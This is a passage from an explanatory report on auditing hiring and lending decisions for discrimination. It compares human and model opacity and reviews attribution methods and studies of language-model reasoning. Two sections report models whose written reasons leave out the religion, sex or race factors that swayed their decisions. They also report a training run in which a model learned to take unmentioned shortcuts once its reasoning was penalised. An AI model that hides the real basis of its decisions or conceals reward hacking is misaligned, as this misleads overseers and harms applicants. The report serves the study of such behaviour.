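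These are correlations, and something else about the defendants could explain them. Ludwig and Mullainathan ran an experiment in which people played a judge and saw randomly altered mug shots. Participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced, which suggests that appearance can affect such decisions, though the participants weren't judges. The researchers didn't have to ask judges for their reasons, and judges would probably not have mentioned how heavy a defendant's face looked.

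### Using predicted risk to compare groups

A similar approach can reveal group disparities that don't show up in ordinary statistics. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by police in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk people they believed were carrying a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Officers found a weapon in only 1.7% of frisks.

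Analysts often test for bias by comparing people who are alike on every recorded fact. For police frisks, this method shrinks the racial gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. But one recorded fact was whether the officer noticed "furtive movements". Officers recorded these at different rates by race, and they were a poor predictor of whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting for them treats them as a good reason to frisk someone, which can hide bias. Similarly, comparing only job applicants with the same education can hide the effect of an unnecessary diploma requirement.

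Jung and colleagues instead trained a model on the stops from 2008 and 2009 to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon. They then compared people in the later stops who had the same estimated chance. Black and Hispanic people were about 15 percentage points more likely to be frisked than white people with the same estimated risk. This gap was slightly larger than the raw gap because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to have weapons.

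The method has the same limitation as the bail study, because nobody knows whether the people who were not frisked had weapons. The researchers calculated how wrong their estimates could be before the result changed. Large gaps remained even if the estimates were off by an average of half the overall weapon rate. An auditor could use the same method on a hiring model by comparing applicants with the same predicted productivity, but would need good data on how employees perform.

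### What investigators need, and what vendors may not have kept

Kleinberg and colleagues' case depends on new rules that would require companies to store the training data and every other component of a model, and open them to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. If a company deletes its training data, it leaves behind a rule nobody can read and no recruiter to question about it. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues accept that algorithms as people use them today can increase the risk of discrimination.

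Storage would cost money, but they point out that after the 2008 financial crisis, US law required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Someone also has to read the records. In his column, Mullainathan called for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors and said the United States had no proper regulation of this kind. The current federal proposal to stop requiring selection records by race and sex would make the problem worse.

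Better records would make people easier to examine too. Jung and colleagues could study the police only because officers had to fill in a standard form after every stop. Part of the advantage that Kleinberg and colleagues see in models therefore comes from keeping records, and an employer could also keep records of human recruiters' decisions. But records don't let anyone rerun a person's decision with one fact changed, as they could with a model.

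Their argument fits language models less well. They limit it to cases where the training program, the screening rule and the training data are all fixed, stored objects. An employer that uses a language model through a vendor may have none of the three, and the vendor may refuse to release the training data. The employer's instructions to the model partly replace a chosen outcome, and they can be as vague as a manager's wish for "good workers". Jung and colleagues warn that such models might reward loose ideas of "leadership" or "fit" in ways that disadvantage some groups.

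Even when an investigator cannot trace a gap to its source, they can still test a model on thousands of paired applications, more than a person could review. Changing the instructions and measuring the gap again may give clues about the cause. But these tests need access to the version that made the decision. If the vendor has replaced it by the time a rejected applicant sues, the investigator will be testing a different model.

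## The dispute over whether people are just as opaque

A model that nobody can test tells a rejected applicant about as much as a recruiter who says that she "didn't seem the right fit". Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that critics of opaque models overestimate how much anyone can learn about human decisions, and so hold models to a standard that no person meets. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* (2024), sets out their reasoning before attacking it:

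1. Opaque models are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque models should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

The second premise relies on the fact that we already let people make these decisions. If the little we can learn about a judge's thinking is enough to let the judge set bail, learning as much about a model should be enough to let the model set it.

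One standard they criticize comes from a committee of the UK's House of Lords, which wrote in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Judges would fail this test. Trial judges decide which witnesses to believe, and because appeal courts didn't see the witnesses testify, they seldom overturn those decisions. A judge may also settle on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent to support it, and the written reasons may not show that order.

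Zerilli and colleagues are less hostile to transparency than Hill's summary suggests, and they favour a legal right to an explanation. They object to the demand for a model's inner workings, which nobody makes of a person. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night, she might explain that she overspent last week and is saving for a home, and nobody asks about the state of her neurons. An insurer could give a similar reason for a model's output, for example that a driver would have qualified for the cheapest price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

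### What people can say about their own decisions

Much of the support for the first premise goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. When the interviewers suggested that position might have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

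In another study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight tests of this kind, memorising the related words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly can't observe how they reach a decision, so they name whatever cause seems likely. If so, outsiders should name similar causes, and in one study they did. Participants read an extract from a novel, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and others without it. The description made no measurable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the impact. People who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect.

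The study most relevant to hiring used a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most viewers of the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most viewers of the cold version found them irritating. Viewers of the cold version said that these traits had made them dislike him. But the traits were essentially the same in both films, so the dislike must have come first. A recruiter who dislikes a candidate for some other reason could sincerely blame the candidate's accent.

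These studies show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accepted that the other reasons participants gave may often have been right, because the influence under study was seldom the only one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the fabrics and settled on the last pair, but not know why that pair appealed to her. That is real self-knowledge, but someone looking for discrimination needs to know the cause.

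In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but three times used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these cases. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, some cited features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the wording of the reasons for swapped and real choices did not differ significantly on measures such as certainty and specificity.

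This effect is usually called choice blindness, but some of the participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet out of politeness. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps. Once told about the swaps, they correctly identified more than four fifths of those they had not mentioned. Their pupils also widened more at swapped photographs than at ordinary ones, even when they said nothing. Ten participants never spoke up, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. When the researchers used black-and-white faces, closer to the original study, a second group identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned, so some of the original blindness may be real.

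This makes people look less ignorant of their own choices, but it doesn't make their explanations more trustworthy. Eight of the ten participants who had stayed silent said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. A recruiter may likewise give an investigator fluent, specific reasons that are invented, whether the recruiter is mistaken or just going along with the situation.

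People are also poor at noticing their own bias. In three surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In the paper's last study, people thought a peer was biased for explaining a test result in a self-serving way, but saw no bias in their own equally self-serving explanations. Pronin (2007) argues that this is partly because people look for bias by searching their thoughts, although bias tends to operate unconsciously. A recruiter who honestly searches for prejudice and finds none has therefore learned little, but may become more confident of being unbiased.

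The best recent evidence that people can report how they make choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed on nine features, such as size and kitchen quality. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight each person gave each feature, then compared the estimates with the weights the person reported. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the average was 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

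The researchers tested whether participants were just inferring their weights from their own choices by showing those choices to other people and paying them to estimate the weights accurately. These observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants probably knew something that their choices didn't reveal. Older studies had found less self-knowledge partly because they assumed that everyone weighs all the features. Only about 40% of these participants did, while the rest used shortcuts such as going by a single feature.

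However, choosing a home from a table of features is much easier to report on than judging a person. Morris and colleagues did not test social choices, and they note that people may not want to know about their social biases or admit to them. The accuracy of participants' reports also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others, so an investigator can't tell from a recruiter's confidence whether to believe the recruiter's account. A recruiter can probably say roughly how much sales experience counted, but nobody has shown that recruiters can say how much an applicant's accent or sex counted.

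### Why people seem easier to understand

Models cause more alarm than people do, which is odd if people are so hard to see into. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues tested one explanation, as Young (2022) describes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*. Participants read about a person or an algorithm predicting reoffending, finding disease in an MRI scan or choosing whom to hire from a video interview. In all three cases, they said they understood the person's decision process better than the algorithm's.

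Other participants first had to explain how the person or the algorithm would reach the decision. Trying to explain it lowered their ratings of how well they understood it, and the drop was larger for the person than for the algorithm. In some cases the difference between the two ratings disappeared.

People seem to assume that others make decisions the way they would. When the researchers told participants that even non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, participants felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. When participants thought about how they differed from a radiologist, they felt they understood the radiologist less.

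These experiments measured how well people *feel* they understand a decision-maker, so they can't show that people and models are equally opaque. They do suggest that the widespread feeling that human decisions are clearer is a poor reason to demand more of models. They may also help explain why a rejected applicant might accept "not the right fit" from a recruiter, since the applicant can imagine having the same impression.

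### Reasons to ask more of models

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that the kinds of reasons we give for people's actions are sometimes not enough to explain an algorithm's decisions. On Lion Air Flight 610, a flight-control program in a Boeing 737 Max pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor had sent it the wrong angle, and 189 people died. Saying that the program "believed" the plane was going up leaves out that its designers had made it rely heavily on one sensor. Similarly, a patient with a low score from the health-care model would have needed to know that its designers had used cost to stand in for illness.

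Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that a fault in the brain can sometimes explain a person's behaviour too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But scientists usually know too little about the brain to explain decisions that way, whereas engineers can examine and change a model's design. Because of this control, people are also more responsible for what their models do than for how other people's minds work.

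Günther and Kasirzadeh add a second case, in which a model has no reasons that anyone could put into words. An image classifier might combine the colour values of several pixels into a quantity such as x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³, which corresponds to no familiar idea. Any plain-language reason would be an approximation, and nobody could check whether it was faithful. They conclude that we then have to rely on explanations of the model's design. This case is less persuasive than the aircraft example, because a list of such quantities would not help a rejected applicant or a court. It may be a better argument for testing the model's decisions, or for not using the model at all.

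Zerilli and colleagues themselves think a stricter standard would probably make sense if models became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They also wrote in 2018 that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that models had more potential for transparency than people. Kleinberg and colleagues argued nearly that a year later, on the grounds that investigators can rerun and retrain a model. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, the first premise is true but the second is doubtful, because a model's greater potential for transparency is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard.

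Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the first premise by arguing that people are sometimes more transparent than algorithms. When people give a reason, they tend to commit themselves to acting on it. A recruiter who rejects someone for lack of experience, then hires someone with no more experience, can expect colleagues to complain. Even an invented reason can therefore become a real one later. In follow-up studies of choice blindness, people who had explained choosing a face they hadn't actually chosen tended to pick that face when they chose again. By contrast, if a separate explanation method wrongly reports that a risk model relied on age when it relied on ethnicity, the report doesn't change the model, and the error remains until a programmer fixes it.

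This helps later applicants more than the first one, who was already rejected for the real reason, whatever it was. It also depends on someone comparing the recruiter's decisions. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly act in line with the reasons they give, but complaints may be rare because few people keep the records needed to notice. A recruiter whose only stated reason is "fit" has made no commitment that anyone could check. Peters knows of no study that compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

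Peters mentions Jocelyn Maclure's reply that legal norms and social checks can compensate for the limits of individual judges. But Zerilli and colleagues doubt that groups examine reasons very carefully. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person said "because I have to make copies", which is hardly a reason. They admit that an office queue is very different from a high-level committee.

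### Whether human opacity is more familiar

Hill grants that models may be as transparent as people and disputes the second premise instead. He starts from the fear that an AI system might follow its instructions in some disastrous way that no person would consider, such as turning the universe into paper clips. Giving plausible reasons for its decisions, as people do, would not make such a system safe and might hide the danger.

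Hill expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, but thinks models may discriminate, and conceal it, in new ways. He argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are stable and much the same in everyone, while models change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. He denies that demanding more transparency from models is a double standard, because he would demand the same from a new kind of human whose hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable.

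The claim that people are much the same doesn't fit the evidence on noise well. Federal judges who were given the same invented cases often chose very different sentences. Some of the large employers in the résumé experiments favoured men, while others favoured women. The participants choosing homes also used different methods. By contrast, the nine language models that scored cover letters in the study by Pagan and colleagues ranked the candidates very similarly.

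Hill could reply that people make the same *kinds* of error, even if to different degrees. Anchoring, for example, appeared reliably across dozens of samples. Employers and courts also have long experience of prejudice against women and minorities and know some of the places to look for it. They had no such experience of language models' preference for machine-written résumés. This version of the argument is much stronger because it relies on people's errors being familiar rather than uniform.

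But human decisions can hide unfamiliar patterns too. Ludwig and Mullainathan needed a model to discover that judges jailed defendants with heavier faces less often, a pattern unfamiliar even to staff at a public defender's office. We may think we know all the important human biases partly because we have mostly looked for the ones we expected. Hill's argument also doesn't show that an explanation is the right safeguard against a new kind of bias. An explanation won't help much if a model can give plausible reasons while discriminating in a way nobody has thought of.

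### What equal treatment would require

Even if people and models are equally opaque, that alone is no reason to require less explanation for a model's decisions, since we could instead require more from human decision-makers. A judge's bail decisions have serious consequences even though judges are familiar, and people may have accepted unexplained decisions only because they had no alternative.

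Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to depend on what is at stake. For low-stakes uses such as recommending web pages, it may be enough to check in advance that a person is qualified or a model is certified. For sensitive decisions such as parole, they would add regular performance checks, which could include independent reviews and published reasons. Applied consistently, this standard would subject many human decision-makers to much more scrutiny.

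Holding models and people to the same standard could still mean more scrutiny for models. One objection to this parity is that a single model can decide about millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also affect millions, and that a wider effect raises the stakes for any decision-maker. By that reasoning, a model that screens applicants for hundreds of employers needs closer checking than a recruiter at one of them.

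Another objection is that a person who decides badly can lose a job or go to prison, while a model can't. One reply is that people need such threats because, unlike models, they have motives that can lead them astray. But the companies that sell models have such motives too, so this reply doesn't justify demanding less of those companies.

The same principle can also require different things of people and models because some kinds of openness are more burdensome than others. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that we have a default reason to make any important decision as transparent as we can without unreasonable burden. Letting an investigator rerun a model on altered files may be little trouble for its owner. An investigator cannot rerun a recruiter, and searching the recruiter's private messages for signs of prejudice would be intrusive. Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest in a footnote that people's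 right to privacy might itself justify requiring more transparency of machines, which have no such right.

Employers could still check recruiters' decisions more closely than they usually do, by having recruiters write down how much each qualification should count before they read any applications, then comparing those weights with their decisions. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests that people may overlook some of their own mental processes because they aren't paying attention to them, and that training could help. It proposes a similar check of whether the weights people report after training are closer to the weights in their actual choices.

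## Whether explanations reveal bias

Researchers can check a model in a similar way, by comparing the factors that change its decisions with an explanation of those decisions. The explanation may come from a separate method or, if the model is a language model, from its own written reasoning.

### How Shapley values divide up a score

Shapley values, which split an applicant's score into a contribution from each feature, are a widely used form of feature attribution. They come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its members. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, give the formula. In simplified notation:

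contribution of j = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j, where n is the total number of features and s is the number in S. The term v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary.

If an applicant's features are revealed one at a time, the average score can move at each step. The size of a step depends on the order, so the formula averages over all possible orders. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. With 20 features, each has 524,288 possible sets S, so software usually estimates the contributions.

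In the earlier example, 450 of 500 women, but only 50 of 500 men, had been out of work for more than a year. Suppose a model gives 40 points to anyone with such a gap and 80 points to everyone else. Sex is one of its two inputs, but the model ignores it. The average score is 60, and a woman with a gap scores 40, so the contributions of her sex and her employment gap must add up to −20.

Calculating Shapley values requires deciding how the unrevealed features vary. In the *marginal* version, they vary as they do among all applicants, and in the *conditional* version, as they do among applicants who share the revealed features.

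| Revealed features | Average score, marginal | Average score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Woman | 60 | 44 |
| Employment gap | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of one half. In the marginal version:

sex: ½(60 − 60) + ½(40 − 40) = 0

employment gap: ½(40 − 60) + ½(40 − 60) = −20

The explanation lists sex as contributing nothing to any applicant's score, although women average 44 points and men 76. This is accurate in one sense, since changing the applicant's sex in the file would not change her score. But an auditor who looked only for a contribution from sex would miss the proxy that puts women an average of 32 points behind men.

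The conditional version gives −8 for sex and −12 for the employment gap. This is a hint of the disadvantage to women, but the woman might wrongly think the model had deducted eight points for her sex. An auditor needs to know which version produced an attribution.

Either version draws attention to the employment gap. To learn that the gap is a proxy for sex, the auditor then has to count how many men and women have one. If the company has deleted sex from its files, the explanation won't help the auditor make that count.

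Attributions can also reveal unequal treatment that doesn't show in the final decisions. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. The attributions would differ even though the approval rates would look equal.

A company that wants to hide discrimination can make post hoc explanations of its model look innocent. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that such explanations can't certify that a model reasons fairly, though they sometimes show that it doesn't.

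### Finding unfair predictions and ranking models

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well attributions find bias in hate-speech detection models. Such a model may rate a harmless comment as toxic because it mentions Muslims or Black people. The researchers applied 16 variants of attribution methods to five models, using comments that mentioned race, gender or religion.

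The researchers first measured how unfair each prediction was by swapping the group in the comment, for example from "black" to "white", and recording how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed. They then checked whether the attribution gave a large score to the word naming the group. If attributions reveal bias, the two measures should rise and fall together.

The best explanation methods generally revealed bias. One of these methods removes a word and records how the prediction changes. Another measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. Wang and colleagues used this second method to flag half of the race-related predictions made by the model Qwen3-4B. Swapping the racial group changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 points in the rest.

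Two language models asked to find the bias both did worse than the attributions. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as relying on bias or stereotypes, and the swap affected those 86 less than the others. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, flagged 399, which the swap did affect more than the rest.

The attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest model. The researchers took versions of the same model that developers had tried to make fairer in different ways. They ranked the versions by how much weight the attributions gave to words for groups, then compared this with a ranking by actual unfairness on new comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as ranking the versions by a swap test on a sample of comments, and the swap test often took less computation.

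Wang and colleagues suggest that efforts to make a model fairer can change how its attributions work. A high score for the word "Muslim" may therefore mean different things in two versions of a model, even if high scores reliably mark the worst predictions within one version. An employer choosing between two screening models would do better to test both on paired applications than to compare their explanations.

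The successful part of the study tested attributions under favourable conditions, because the researchers had a list of the words that name each group and knew which words to check. Nobody has such a list for the verbs and hobbies that might act as proxies for sex in a résumé.

They also left out models that write reasoning before answering. When they tried such models, the attributions pointed mostly to that reasoning and not to the comment. An auditor might instead read the reasoning to learn what in an application mattered to one of these models.

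### What language models leave out of their reasoning

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that change a language model's decisions but rarely appear among its written reasons. They tested seven models from 2025 on deciding which candidates to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit. The tests used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications.

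The search was automatic, so the researchers didn't have to choose the biases to look for. It worked like this:

1. A language model read 30 applications for each task and proposed factors that might affect decisions, such as the applicant's sex or the formality of the writing. It did not see any of the decisions.
2. For each factor, a language model rewrote applications in two versions, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed or reversed it. Another check discarded factors whose rewrites changed too much else, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.
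3. The model under test decided on both versions and wrote out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test checked whether the factor had pushed decisions in one direction.
5. Another language model read the reasoning to see whether the model had cited the factor as a reason.

The statistical test was McNemar's test, which ignores every pair where both versions got the same decision. Suppose a model decides on 1,000 pairs of loan applications, and 90 pairs get different decisions. In 60 of them the model approves only the version with a woman's name, and in 30 only the version with a man's. If sex made no difference, each of the 90 should be equally likely to go either way, so about 45 would favour the woman. The test statistic is:

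(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about once in 600 tries. The effect size is the difference in approval rates, which is (60 − 30) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

Testing many factors will produce some apparent effects by chance. The researchers therefore divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of factors they tested. With 50 factors, each would have to be significant at the 0.1% level, and the example above would not pass.

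They counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision had flipped. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant counted as citing it, but repeating a fact from the application did not. They set the threshold above zero partly because the language model that checked the reasoning made mistakes. On a sample of 100, it agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and it tended to mark factors as cited when people did not, so the search probably missed some unmentioned factors.

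To check the whole method, the researchers instructed one model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The search found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all of the open ones.

### Which factors went unmentioned

The table shows in how many of the seven models Arcuschin and colleagues found each unmentioned effect, and its size in percentage points. Some models have more than one estimate for the same effect because the search tried several ways of signalling sex or race.

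| Applicants favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models (2.8–5.1) | 5 models (1.5–2.8) | 3 models (2.6–6.0) |
| Black or other minority applicants | 5 models (2.7–5.1) | 2 models (2.0–6.0) | 4 models (2.6–5.8) |
| Members of minority religions | None | 1 model (3.7) | None |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model (4.0) | None | None |
| People with better English | None | 3 models (2.1–4.8) | None |
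| People who wrote formally | None | 2 models (3.3–4.4) | None |

Every effect of sex favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. The résumé experiments found the opposite when employers saw distinctively Black names. An auditor who tested only for harm to women and minorities would have missed these effects, although US law also protects men and white people against disparate treatment.

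The preference for formal writing and good English could put immigrants at a disadvantage. But Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any factor that consistently shifts decisions, whether or not it is fair to use, so calling this preference a bias does not settle whether a lender should be allowed to consider how well an applicant writes English.

The direction of the effects is less certain than their existence. A woman's name may affect a model differently on a résumé from a mostly male occupation than on a nurse's résumé, and the study did not vary the job to test this. However, the effects of sex and race appeared across several models and all three tasks. Earlier researchers who intervened on models' internal representations of race and sex also found that these representations drove similar biases. The sizes of the effects are less certain, since about a third have 95% confidence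 intervals that include zero.

In the clearest example, Claude Sonnet 4 received the same loan application twice, with one sentence about the applicant's religion changed. It rejected one version on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. A loan officer who read only one of them would probably have found it reasonable.

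Across 2,500 such pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, it gave plausible reasons that left out a factor that had affected its choices.

Even so, a rejected applicant couldn't use this result to prove that they were rejected because of their religion. The study's p-value for the effect, about one in a million, implies that roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 the other way. Many of the flips may have had little to do with religion.

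### How much the models cited openly

The models' written reasoning revealed many of the factors that changed their hiring decisions, such as international experience and how close the candidate lived to the job. In the loan task, the search excluded 97% of the factors proposed for one model, QwQ-32B, because they appeared in its reasoning. But the search excluded most such factors before testing their effects, so the study can't show how many of them affected decisions.

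The models also differed greatly in what they disclosed. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related factor in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. Grok would note, for example, that a candidate was probably from an underrepresented minority, judging by the name. In admissions it sometimes counted this in the applicant's favour, but in loan decisions it called such details irrelevant.

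A model that says race is irrelevant could be right, or race could still have influenced it. The search counts the statement as a citation of race in both cases, so the table would not show the bias. A reader who sees race mentioned at least knows to test for its influence. Most of GPT-4.1's responses never mention race, so they don't give the reader that clue.

Having a model write out its reasoning may also reduce its bias without revealing the bias that remains. Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 points in hiring, while an earlier study using the same résumés found 6 to 12. The difference fits the earlier study's finding that models are less biased when they reason in writing first. But the newer study's stricter statistics also exclude some effects, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

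### Training a model not to mention something

A developer who finds improper reasons in a model's written reasoning might train the model not to write them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results.

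During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs track actual shortcuts, there would have been about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the written reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the model was improving.

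In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the model's reasoning, that reasoning mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the mentions to stop in the other run. The comparable run was small, was not part of any product, and involved cheating on tasks, not discrimination. But the risk for hiring is similar. An employer or vendor who penalises a model for writing about race could end up with one that still uses race but whose reasoning no longer mentions it.

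### Whether people can use what they see

An accurate explanation helps only if the person reading it can recognise unfairness. Wang and colleagues also ran a human study, and report that signals from attributions can help people audit a model for fairness. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Jonathan Dodge and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation in a controlled experiment. More than 160 online workers each saw one kind and judged the fairness of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend.

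Some kinds of explanation made people view the model as less fair, while others made them more confident that it was fair. The best kind for exposing a problem depended on whether the problem affected the whole model or only particular defendants. People's existing views about using algorithms for such decisions also affected how they reacted. A company that chooses the explanation can therefore influence how fair people think the model is, even if the explanation is entirely true.

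Other tools show figures for whole groups. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built, with help from human resources staff, a dashboard called FairAware for a model that suggests vacancies to job seekers. It used data on 10,000 invented candidates, with biases built in. The dashboard scored each group on four measures of fairness, including the selection-rate ratio, and combined the four into an overall score.

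The researchers asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to choose an attribute, such as age, and find the group that fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly and 14 were wrong. The other 14 gave unclear answers, usually naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female").

Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed. Their scores on a test of how the measures worked did not predict success, and neither did how well they thought they understood the dashboard. The median test score was only 43%, even after participants had used the dashboard. Verheyden and colleagues point out that the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst, so someone can pick the right group without knowing what the scores mean. Younger participants did somewhat better, but human resources employees did no better than job seekers.

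People in the study who were familiar with fairness measures felt that they understood the dashboard much better, but their test scores were barely higher. This suggests that confidence is a poor guide to who should check a hiring model. The study doesn't prove that making people spend longer would help, since more careful people may simply take more time.

Finding the cause of a gap seems to have been harder. One page of the dashboard showed how attributes such as age and work experience were related, which could help participants find the cause of a bias. Only ten of the 70 used it that way. Of the seven who called it the most helpful page, only two had used it for the task.

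### Which explanations expose which biases

Attributions are best at exposing a model's direct use of a protected trait or a word that names it, such as the penalty Amazon's recruiting tool gave the word "women's". They can show that a word such as "executed" raised a score, but not that the word is a proxy for sex. They also cannot show that a model was built to predict the wrong outcome, as the health-care model was.

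Written reasoning can reveal a dubious standard that the model applies openly, such as rejecting candidates because they live far from the job. It is much less reliable for revealing the use of sex, race and religion, which many models used without citing them. Group figures like those in FairAware can show that women are losing out in any of these ways, but not which one.

If an explanation mentions religion, an auditor has a reason to run paired tests with the religion changed, but the lack of a mention isn't a reason to skip them.

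## Whether testing outcomes is enough, and who can do it

A hiring model can pass a paired test and still be unfair to women, because that test checks for only one kind of unfairness. Auditors can check for other kinds by comparing selection rates and error rates, and each test needs different data.

Comparing selection rates shows whether one group gets through a hiring process less often than another. An auditor can do this with only the decisions and each applicant's group. The comparison doesn't show whether the rejected applicants were qualified, or whether the model responded to their sex or race.

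A paired test shows whether changing one attribute changes the decision. The auditor has to be able to run the model, but doesn't need to know how anyone performed at work. An error-rate comparison shows whether the model makes more mistakes about one group, for example by rejecting more of the good candidates in that group. The auditor has to know which candidates were good, including those who were rejected.

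Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company, and 400 of each would do the job well. The company's model has no information about sex. It selects anyone with an unbroken five-year work record, which 300 men and 300 women have. Such a record is a good sign among the men but a weaker one among the women, because many of the best female applicants took time off to raise children.

| | Men | Women |
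|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hired | 300 | 300 |
| Hired and did the job well | 240 | 160 |
| Rejected but would have done it well | 160 | 240 |

The selection-rate ratio is 1, and changing an applicant's sex doesn't change the model's output, so the model passes both tests. It fails an error-rate comparison because it rejects 60% of the good female applicants and 40% of the good male applicants.

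The company would struggle to discover this from its own records, which would show only that 80% of the men it hired did well, compared with 53% of the women. A manager could easily conclude that the model was too generous to women.

### Causes, untested attributes and unrecorded groups

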